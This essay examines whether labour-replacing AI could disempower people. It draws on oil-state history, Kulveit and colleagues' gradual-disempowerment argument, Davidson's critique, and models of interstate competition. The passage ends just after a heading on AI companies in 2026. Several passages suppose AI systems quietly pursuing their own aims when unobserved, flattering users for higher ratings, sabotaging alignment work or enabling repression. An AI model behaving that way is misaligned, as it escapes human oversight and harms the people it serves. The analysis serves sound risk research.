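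In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle East average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Eibl and Hertog report that Obiang's small entourage monopolised the oil money and that the state barely existed outside the security services.

Writers on AI sometimes overlook the oil-rich states that provide generously for their people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is very hard to reconcile with Oman's child death rate of nine per thousand.

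Oman and Equatorial Guinea are less well matched than they look, though. Equatorial Guinea didn't export much oil until the 1990s, decades after Oman, so for much of the period its rulers had no oil money to withhold. It also started from a worse position. In absolute terms, child deaths fell by about 150 per thousand in both countries. Of the eleven non-OECD countries with the highest resource income per person, Equatorial Guinea may be the only one whose rulers have felt no political need to share the money.

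Oman's own history is a better comparison because its policy changed completely within a few years. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, was obsessed with avoiding debt and refused to share the new oil wealth. He thought education would spread rebellion and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In 1968 he budgeted 75% of spending for defence, 1.3% for health and 0.8% for education.

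A left-wing insurgency had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Its main grievance was that Oman remained poor while oil revenue grew and living standards rose in neighbouring Gulf countries. By 1968 the rebels were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. A second movement then began to organise young people in the north, and in 1970 it attacked the armed forces there. In July of that year Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

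Total spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. The number of schools grew from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Oil revenue was growing fast enough for Qaboos to expand the army as well. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

### The ruler or the revolt

If Qaboos built schools because he was kinder or more sensible than his father, it matters a great deal who rules. If he built them because of the rebellion, a structural account explains more, since any ruler facing the same threat would have had the same reason.

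The insurgency alone did not make Said spend. He faced it for five years and still refused, which helped bring about his overthrow. Others in the regime had disagreed with him well before the coup. The interior minister told British diplomats in 1968 that the country needed much faster development, and at the end of 1969 the British consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. So Qaboos was probably fairly replaceable, in that another successor would have had similar advice and the same reason to follow it.

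Britain's influence makes Oman a special case, and much of the evidence comes from British diplomats who had supported the coup. Eibl and Hertog argue that the diplomats would have complained if Qaboos had been reluctant to develop the country, as they had about his father. Eibl and Hertog also found that rulers of other Arabian oil monarchies rapidly expanded welfare after similar threats, including in countries with no colonial presence and no palace coup.

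To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, they tested it on countries around the world since 1950. They used expert ratings of movements that wanted to overturn the political system, and counted a movement as a serious threat if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. They separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from separatist ones, because better clinics are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own state. A country counted as oil-rich if its oil income was consistently at least $500 per person. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from the records of unthreatened countries, what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat.

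The table gives the average effects over the following 15 years. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Threat to central government, oil-rich | Threat to central government, oil-poor | Separatist threat, oil-rich | Separatist threat, oil-poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | +0.25* | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Equal access to education (0–4 scale) | +0.22* | −0.09 | +0.36* | −0.12* |
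| Primary enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7* | −5.9* | −8.9* | +11.5* |
| Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0* | −0.5 | +0.4 | −5.5* |

All four outcomes improved only where an oil-rich government faced a movement that wanted to replace it. Governments without oil may have had the same motive, but they had to choose between spending on soldiers and spending on schools. A second method, which accounted for each country's oil income, confirmed the result for every outcome except primary enrolment.

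The samples are small, however. The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is based on nine threatened oil states, and each separatist result is based on three to seven countries. The benefit appeared only after left-wing threats, perhaps because religious and fascist movements demanded redistribution less clearly.

Two further limits affect what the study can show about the intelligence curse. Threats do not arise at random, and a ruler who neglects people may provoke them. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether unthreatened rulers with oil provide less than rulers without it, so their study cannot show that oil itself causes neglect. Their theory implies that Obiang neglected his people because no mass movement seriously threatened him, but they do not examine his case closely enough to rule out his character as the cause.

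The evidence therefore supports a structural explanation of why some oil-rich rulers become generous, though individual rulers still have a good deal of influence over when they do. It also answers part of Drago and Laine's objection that a regime which has bought off its people could later return to repression. Oman's leftist movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet its government still provides generous services. Welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents a shared grievance.

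Omanis received services without gaining control over the government. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich elites to prefer welfare to representative institutions because welfare costs them little and lets them keep control of policy. Physical repression also increased after every type of threat, in both rich and poor countries.

### Norway and institutions that came before the oil

Norway is the best-known oil state whose citizens kept their prosperity and their political rights. When companies struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had an effective bureaucracy with little corruption. Its government now saves much of the oil proceeds in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, has said it is hard to judge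 how far others could copy this, especially countries at a very different stage of development.

One country cannot prove that its earlier institutions made the difference. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares each of twelve countries with a weighted average of countries that had no comparable oil shock and had followed a similar path beforehand. On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than in the comparison. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. The less democratic countries scored lower than their comparisons, except Gabon, where political reforms followed the shock.

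Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) had similarly found that larger oil discoveries slowed the move to democracy in autocracies but had no such effect in countries that were already democratic.

Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti for the claim that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that study focuses mainly on the peak of discoveries, after which new finds become rarer. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that leaders then shut out rivals to keep what remains for themselves, and that democratic institutions make this harder. Their results support the view that institutions built beforehand protect people, but the motive they describe depends on the resource starting to run short.

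Norway is also only a partial test of how a state behaves when it does not need its people's work. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegian governments still depend on people who work and pay tax, and they conscript some of them into the army. Norway shows that a democracy can handle an enormous windfall while it still needs its people, but no country has yet shown what a democracy does when it no longer needs them.

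### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil states sell most of their oil to countries whose economies depend on human work. Those countries can impose sanctions, and the rulers of oil states often need foreign protection, as Oman's did. A state whose own AI and robots produced most of what its rulers wanted would be less exposed to outside pressure.

But most countries would probably buy AI from foreign companies and collect little of the profit. Oil producers before the 1970s may be a better comparison for them, and Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a curse in that period. This is only mildly reassuring, because those governments still needed their people's work. A government that lost its income-tax base to a foreign AI company might lack both the money and a reason to fund schools.

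Oil also runs out, and its price can collapse. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, describe Middle Eastern producers introducing new taxes and cutting the subsidies that had supported citizens for generations. A ruler who expects oil income to end has a reason to train a workforce that can replace that income. Drago and Laine argue that AI will not run out, so this reason would disappear. But rulers would also lose the motive to grab a shrinking resource. AI income might also be less reliable than oil income, because competition between suppliers could push prices close to cost, which would pass most of the gains to buyers and leave governments little rent to collect.

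Oil-rich states still need workers, but those workers do not have to be citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine in ten residents and do most of the work outside government. The rulers still share a great deal of wealth with their citizens, which suggests that people can keep a claim on the state even when others do most of the work. The migrants have few political rights. The economy depends on them as a group, but each is easy to replace and send home. Being needed as workers gives people little bargaining power if the ruler can always find someone else.

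The most worrying difference is that oil-funded armies consist of people. Eibl and Hertog explain that rulers who repress a revolt risk defections from the security forces or a wider conflict that removes them from power. This risk is part of what makes welfare attractive. The AI surveillance and drones that Drago and Laine expect would make repression safer for whoever controlled them, so people's support would matter less. Gulf monarchies have also been better at distributing benefits than at gathering information about their societies, and AI could remedy that weakness. A future Sultan Said might therefore be able to ignore a rebellion for much longer, provided the people closest to him could not turn the machines against him.

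## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without anyone seizing power

A sultan with an automated army would still be the one giving the orders. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that AI could eventually leave even rulers without real influence. Their argument, which Kulveit and colleagues also published as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, consists of six claims:

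1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side through explicit alignment, which includes purchases as well as votes, and through implicit alignment, the systems' need for people, which is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
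4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps in the end unable to survive.

The third claim matters most to the argument because it implies that people who lose their work also lose some of their deliberate control. A boycott works only if customers have money to spend, and a vote works only if officials act on the result. The fourth claim doesn't depend on unemployment, because a company that profits from keeping people hooked on an app could use AI to do it better even if every user kept their job.

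The first claim is contentious. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average Americans generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, and that the rich got their way on only 53% of the rest. Kulveit and his co-authors say they do not mean that today's systems are just, only that AI threatens whatever alignment exists. That is a fair defence, but if ordinary citizens already have limited influence, they have less to fall back on when that alignment starts to weaken.

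The idea that humanity could lose control without a takeover predates the work of Kulveit and colleagues. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that gets better at hitting targets people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while losing what they care about, such as being safe. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, includes harm from systems with so many creators that none is accountable. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why society works tolerably well for people now, and therefore what AI might undo.

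### The economy

People steer the economy by working and by spending what they earn. Firms have to offer pay and conditions that workers will accept, and make what people will pay for. AI that replaces workers would end most wages and, with them, most people's spending power. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect firms to let AI systems decide what to buy, build and invest in, since waiting for human approval would slow them down.

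"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they can still live well, perhaps much better than today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need because the rest of the economy outbids them for land, energy and other basics.

Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct 95% of the world's wealth, and AI systems that answer to nobody direct the other 5%. The wealth people direct grows by 5% a year, because they spend some of the returns, while the wealth the AI systems direct grows by 10%. After about 63 years, each group directs half of the total. People are then about 22 times as rich as they were, which few of them would experience as a loss of power. But the supply of land is fixed. If its price has kept pace with total wealth, which has grown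 about 42-fold, people can afford only about half as much land as they could at the start. After another century, they direct about 1% of total wealth and can afford about 1% as much land as at the start.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described a similar sequence in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thinks people might enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time without anything pushing them out. The frightening phase would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. A family's acre of land might then look like a selfish waste to anyone who would rather use the same energy to run millions of digital beings.

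*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler pathway, in which generally capable AI displaces human labour until people cannot afford to survive. This pathway covers only absolute disempowerment and leaves out the comfortable decades in which people might still be able to change course.

All of these accounts need an explanation of how wealth first comes to be outside human direction. The 5% in the calculation is an assumption, and without it people's share never falls.

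### Culture

People create culture, pass it on and live by it. This has limited which ideas could last, because groups whose beliefs ruined their workers or soldiers tended to lose out to other groups. Once AI does the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are terrible for people and still prosper economically. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who rejects much of the wider argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

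AI can also take over the supply of culture by writing the songs, news and political arguments and by providing companionship. Relative disempowerment would mean that people still enjoy plenty of culture but have little part in shaping it. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people can't stop harmful ideas from spreading. Some people already hold one such idea, that humanity ought to make way for AI.

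Davidson objected that as long as people have the money, they decide what sells. He argued that people who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture forms people's preferences, so whoever produces most of it influences what people later choose. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan whose owners have almost no economic power but still influence right-wing debate in the United States.

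His example shows that influence does not require wealth, but it doesn't show that the largest producer of content has the most influence. People have limited time to read and watch things. A group that funded 1% of all AI-made content could probably fill that time with material about as engaging as the rest, and people might well prefer it if it was on their side.

### The state: taxes, security forces and law

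A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in its army and police, and write and apply its laws. On taxes, Kulveit and colleagues largely agree with Drago and Laine that a government funded by AI firms, much like a rentier state, would have less reason to care how its citizens were doing.

Security forces matter because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In February 1986 a Philippine marine commander did not carry out orders to shell a camp where military rebels had gathered, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country the next day. Automated forces would not refuse for reasons of conscience or because they had relatives in the crowd. Protest would then lose much of its power, even in a country that still allowed it.

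AI could improve political representation at first and still lead to people losing influence over the law. Good politicians already rely heavily on advisers, and Duvenaud told Wiblin that AI advice would probably make parties represent voters better in the short run. But once AI systems wrote and interpreted the law, it could become so long and change so quickly that no person could follow it. Citizens could still vote, but they would struggle to tell what they were voting for or whether officials had carried it out.

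A state that had disempowered people only in relative terms might run excellent hospitals while ignoring their views on everything else. If the disempowerment were absolute, people might also lose legal protection for their homes and savings. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that institutions could come to treat human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk.

Drago and Laine worry mainly about powerful actors who no longer need the public. Kulveit and his co-authors think the same process could eventually reach those actors too, leaving even presidents and chief executives dependent on systems they can't overrule. If so, naming a likely winner could be a mistake. Duvenaud said in the interview that he does not fear any particular party taking power and keeping it. He expects competition to push whichever party governs to disempower the population.

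### How the three systems reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why using one system to repair another may fail. Such repairs could include voters taxing the AI economy or a popular movement changing the government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another in ways that either support or undermine human values. Money can pay for a campaign to protect workers or to weaken labour law, and a government can use regulation to restrain AI companies or to shield them from competition. The paper also argues that using one system to correct another shifts the burden, because people come to rely more heavily on the system that does the correcting. That system may be drifting away from human interests as well, since firms, governments and media producers all have reasons to replace slow and expensive people with AI.

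One of the paper's authors, commenting on Davidson's notes, argued that economic and cultural changes could easily feed on each other in a way that costs people their power. Davidson replied that the paper had left him unclear why the links between the systems would not keep them all good, given that they start out good. A small model, which is not from either side, shows what the answer depends on. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> be how far the economy and the state have drifted from what people want, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> the direct push on each, and *k* how strongly each affects the other:

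*m*<sub>1</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *k*·*m*<sub>2</sub>

*m*<sub>2</sub> = *s*<sub>2</sub> + *k*·*m*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose *k* is 0.5. If AI pushes both systems 10 in the wrong direction, both end up 20 away, twice as far as they would have gone separately. If AI pushes the economy 10 in the wrong direction but voters push the state 10 in the right one, the economy ends up only about 6.7 away.

The links between institutions therefore amplify a push toward disempowerment when the institutions share it and weaken it when some oppose it. Much of the argument for mutual reinforcement assumes that institutions all face the same incentives, which is only partly true. A democratic government has to win elections, so it has a reason to resist changes that most voters hate, while a firm may have no such reason. This difference depends on elections continuing to decide who governs.

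### The case of redistribution

Suppose AI has put most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost income, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them as taxpayers, soldiers or officials.

A household that earns 40,000 in wages and receives 10,000 from the state might, after automation, earn nothing and receive 60,000. It would be 20% better off, but if a later government halved its payments, it would lose half its income. Before automation, the same cut would have taken a tenth.

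Davidson was not convinced that the state would matter more than it does now. He pointed out that property already depends entirely on a state that enforces it, and that many people will own capital and not need transfers. One reply was that wages limit the damage from a single theft, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. That seems right, and it applies to small shareholders as well as to people who live on transfers.

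Redistribution could also set citizens against each other. Most people now create their own income, so one person's success rarely leaves another worse off. Duvenaud compares people who live on a fixed basic income to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the rest. Each group would have a reason to argue that other people's ways of life deserve less support, and even to want those people to have less of a voice. He concedes in the interview with Wiblin that the argument isn't decisive, because citizens could join together to demand a larger total. Pensioners in rich democracies have often done that, though governments need their votes.

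The burden-shifting argument shows that redistributive payments are only as secure as people's control over the government that makes them, and that controlling this government becomes more valuable once everyone depends on it for income. The argument does not show that redistribution is a bad idea, since most people in this example would have no income without it.

### If AI obeys its owners, do the owners stay in charge?

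Many critics accept that most people could lose power but doubt that everyone would. They argue that if AI is aligned with its owners, meaning that it faithfully pursues their aims, the owners should remain in charge, and power would then be concentrated among humans.

Davidson makes this case most fully. People will lose their wages, but some of them will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more copies, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the surplus. One of the paper's authors objected that some companies earn more than they spend despite competition, reinvest the surplus and grow, and that AI systems might do the same. But an AI system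 that serves an owner would be reinvesting the owner's money, so the objection holds only if some AI systems have property of their own or stop acting for their owners.

Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control, since they would have strong reasons to keep it and could get the best advice. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solving alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, so the figure is more an expression of his general view than an estimate.

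Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks everyone could still lose power. Only aligning AI with what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, a far more ambitious goal, would rule that out. He expects government AI to serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. Similarly, Britain collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money.

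Kulveit argues that if government AI served a particular president rather than the office, the country would be moving from a republic to a personal dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would resist. An AI system that follows the rules of an office and refuses the officeholder's unlawful orders is a safeguard against a coup, but it also gives the officeholder less control. Whether this reduces or increases human influence depends on whether people can still change the rules.

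The history of kings does not fit a story of quiet decline very well. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to those two and to Louis XVI. Other people took the power these monarchs lost. If humans lost power to AI in a similar way, it would look more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual drift.

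Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), dates the collapse of their wealth and power mainly from the 1880s, about a century after industrialisation took off. Owners can evidently lose their position without anyone planning it. But once again the beneficiaries were other people, including industrialists who owned factories. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting a small share of the machine economy's income forever.

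Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument gives the most detailed account of how everyone might lose. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI models for particular customers. The AI systems sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own when they can get away with it, though they do not seek power. Companies that tolerate this gain an advantage. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the view that satisfying an AI system's wish to make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any other. A minority objects, but its share of wealth shrinks because its members are reluctant to start AI companies or to use AI as freely as others do.

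This scenario could account for the missing 5% in the earlier calculation, and it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed. Those systems would either help fix the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the more familiar risk of power-seeking AI. He adds that people might also solve alignment and then choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests.

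Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he calls gradual disempowerment the "Phase 2" problem. Even if people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, which is Phase 1, he expects them to lose influence afterwards unless they act to prevent it. On the evidence so far, Davidson's argument about obedient AI is stronger. A structural process could plausibly disempower most people, but the case that it would also disempower the owners of reliably obedient AI is much less complete.

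### Would good advice prevent it?

Leaders and citizens with truthful AI advisers should find it easier to see where events are heading. Davidson thinks the few people in charge could then agree to stop, since they would face the same choice repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke the agreement. He argues that handing decisions to aligned AI might even increase people's effective control, because humans are selfish and often incompetent.

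One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even fully aligned personal advisers might not solve collective action problems. Suppose several small states are in an arms race and each has a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty, but they might also race to make binding threats first, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they expected to lose out later. The author was unsure and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

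People can know that an agreement would benefit everyone and still disagree about how to divide the gains. A leader might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Aligned AI would help that leader carry out the plan. Repeated dealings protect against this only if a side that loses one round can still punish the winner in the next.

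Advice can also change the person who receives it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person with one AI adviser. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance on the adviser grows with use and fades with disuse. Under the model's assumptions, an adviser with more influence can achieve more, so it can use its current influence to gain more later.

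The model is deliberately oversimplified, and it leaves out the important possibility that people will draw their own conclusions from advice instead of following it. For example, a driver whose adviser recommends an unexpected turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. People who use advice this way can become better informed without becoming more obedient. The model identifies a danger in advisers that benefit from being trusted, but it cannot show how common that danger would be.

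*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, although these were more common when users discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This weakens the hope that people will demand truthful advisers, because companies that respond to ratings might train AI to flatter. However, the study covers individuals, not governments, and a head of state has better reasons than most users to want advice that is unwelcome but correct.

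*Who's in Charge?* also suggests how small effects on individuals could spread through the whole economy. Before people compete with AI agents directly, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the values of the people in them less well, more and more important work will move away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

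### Would people notice and resist?

A decline that took decades would give people time to object. In a comment to Kulveit and colleagues, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while society built gold statues for AI gods. He called his position far from airtight, but his question is a good one to ask about the more extreme versions of the scenario.

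In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, turns this into a general criticism of gradual scenarios, arguing that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked movements, counter-movements and different policies in different countries. People also respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, long before the loss occurs.

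The criticism is largely fair, though Kulveit and his co-authors do discuss resistance. They expect it to weaken because AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but opposition sometimes fails, and the argument doesn't show that the conflicts he expects would end well for most people.

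Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that disempowerment would be gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and could be over in a few years. Davidson thinks the slower pace means much of the work can wait, because the problem would become clearer as it developed and people could use AI to help solve it.

Waiting is sensible only if people can recognise the problem while they can still reverse it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over military systems might go undetected until people have already ceded authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) partly provides one. It rates effective human agency from 0 to 1 and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence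 and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI doesn't meet that standard by itself, because a country could hand most of its administration to AI and keep its influence if it could still take the work back. But the scale doesn't specify whose influence counts, so a score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has some say or one where a small elite has nearly all of it.

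Duvenaud expects people to notice that they are losing influence, but he thinks noticing will make little difference. He told Wiblin that politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans involved, but will have no workable way to slow automation. He observes that governments have never held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, and may treat AI the same way. He also expects states to restrict protest. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they could block roads every day, and he thinks a state that tolerated this would collapse.

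Wiblin saw a tension in this, because people would lose their political freedom just when they had more time, and more help from AI, to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. That account is coherent, but it no longer describes people losing influence without anyone meaning to take it. Somebody would have to order the crackdown, and it would matter who that was and whether anyone could stop them.

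## Whether competition leaves leaders a choice

A leader might refuse to order a crackdown on protesters, or refuse to let machines take over decisions that people used to make. Structural writers reply that such a leader would eventually lose to a rival with fewer scruples. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this premise, as do Drago and Laine, and it makes the actors in their accounts replaceable. If the premise is only roughly true, or true only over centuries, the people in charge when labour-replacing AI arrives will have real choices.

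### Choosing among the societies that can survive

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model the premise in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of a government above states. In the model, each way of organising a society gives its people a certain level of welfare and its state a certain level of competitiveness against other states. Technology determines which combinations of the two are possible. Competition eliminates states that are too weak, so rulers can choose only among the forms of society that survive.

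Drago and Laine explain in their summary of the model that a new technology can change this set for better or worse. Industry, for instance, favoured free, educated societies. But a technology could make better societies possible than any before while making a harsher kind of society more competitive than all of them. The best society that could survive would then be worse for people than the one they had before.

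An example with two neighbouring states, East and West, shows how this could happen. The numbers are illustrative, not from the paper. Suppose a state survives only if it is at least 80% as competitive as its neighbour.

| Form of society | Competitiveness | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Police state with human workers | 6 | 3 |
| Open society with human workers | 10 | 8 |
| Open society with AI | 11 | 12 |
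| Police state with AI | 15 | 2 |

Before AI, if West is an open society, East needs a score of at least 8 to survive. East's ruler may want a police state, but it would score too low, so competition protects East's people from him. With AI, both states could be open societies, and their people would be better off than ever. But if East builds the automated police state, West needs a score of at least 12, and an open society scores only 11. West has to copy East or fall to it, and its people's welfare drops to 2 either way.

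The result depends heavily on the survival margin. If a state needed only 70% of its neighbour's competitiveness, West would need 10.5 and could stay open. East's ruler also had a choice that West's did not. Two open societies with AI would both have been safe, so nothing forced East to move first, except perhaps a fear that West was about to. In this example, who leads matters only in the state that moves first.

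### How tightly competition constrains states

Dafoe had worked on the underlying idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Some scholars stress how freely societies decide how to use a technology, and others stress how the technology shapes societies. He argued that both can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. A historian of one town will see a lot of choice, while someone who compares whole civilisations over centuries will see much less. He proposed military and economic competition as the mechanism. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited the old saying that technology merely opens a door and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology until one of them gains an advantage from it. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

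Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that national leaders who fear attack or coercion by other countries are more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of technology. However, countries can adopt the same technology without adopting the same form of society. Britain, imperial Germany and Meiji Japan all built railways and steelworks while governing their people in very different ways.

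Competition can also take a long time to eliminate the losers. Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other kinds of political organisation, partly because a more rational economy, with common weights and measures, went together with a greater capacity to wage war. Yet the Hanseatic League, a network of trading towns, held its last general assembly in 1669, and Venice remained an independent republic until 1797. Both survived for centuries after the French and English territorial states arose.

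Since then the survival margin has, if anything, widened. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states were almost never destroyed by force after 1945, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest. Today many weak and badly run states survive next to much stronger ones. If the norm held, a state that kept humans in charge could fall far behind its rivals and still survive. The norm might not hold if AI made conquest quick and easy.

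What states compete for matters as much as how hard they compete. Law & Liberty's *Hayekian Sifting*, an essay on Friedrich Hayek's idea that competition sorts good institutions from bad ones, lists war, trade, migration and imitation as possible channels. It warns that selection could favour regimes that are "great for the state and miserable for human beings". Migration is the most likely of these channels to help ordinary people. *Interstate Competition and Political Stability* models rulers who invest in public goods because capital and workers would otherwise leave. Data on countries since the Second World War partly fit this model, since democracies were less likely to break down when their neighbours were more open.

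Labour-replacing AI would weaken this protection. A ruler who did not need workers would have little reason to care if they left, but would still compete for capital, chips and military strength. This is a better reason to worry about competition than the claim that the ruthless always win, because it specifies what AI would change.

### Welfare states and a universal income

Welfare states are an obvious test of whether competition leaves leaders a choice, since they spend money that a harsher rival could put into factories or weapons. Public social spending is about a fifth of GDP on average across the OECD and nearly a third in France. Exposure to foreign competition has not obviously reduced it. Dani Rodrik found in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) that countries more exposed to trade tend to have larger governments, probably because their citizens want protection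 from swings in world markets.

Competition did force some changes. By the 1980s, several small, rich countries, including Sweden and Denmark, had taxed labour so heavily that employers struggled to compete abroad, and foreign debt was rising. Their governments limited some spending and introduced market pressures into public services, but they kept their welfare states.

A defender of the premise can reply that schools, hospitals and childcare help people work, so competition should favour providing them for as long as people are useful. Pensions are harder to explain this way. Italy spends roughly 16% of its GDP on public pensions, about twice the OECD average, and for decades has shared a single market with countries that spend far less. Its economy has grown slowly, for many reasons, but no rival has displaced the Italian state. A country can evidently support many people who no longer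 work, at least while others still do.

Drago and Laine claim that at a later stage, when hardly anyone works, a universal income could make a state fall behind its rivals. Suppose two automated economies each reinvest 40% of their output and grow by 10% a year. One starts paying its people 5.3% of GDP, the transfer that Marginal Revolution estimated for its drastic scenario, and takes the money entirely from investment. Its growth falls to about 8.7%. The other economy is 13% larger after ten years and 83% larger after fifty.

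That is a real loss, but a state can survive next to a neighbour that is 13% larger. The gap also disappears if the tax falls on what the owners of AI companies would have spent on themselves, because investment then stays the same. Very fast growth would make the payment more dangerous. If both economies had been growing by 100% a year, the same payment, again taken entirely out of investment, would leave the generous state about half the size of its rival within ten years. Their claim therefore depends on explosive growth or on taxes that drive investment away. Falling behind would also count as displacement only if it exposed the state to coercion.

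### What AI companies did in 2026

Competition leaves firms less choice than states, because no norm protects firms from bankruptcy. The leading AI companies are a useful test of how much choice remains, because several had promised to be careful while competing with each other.

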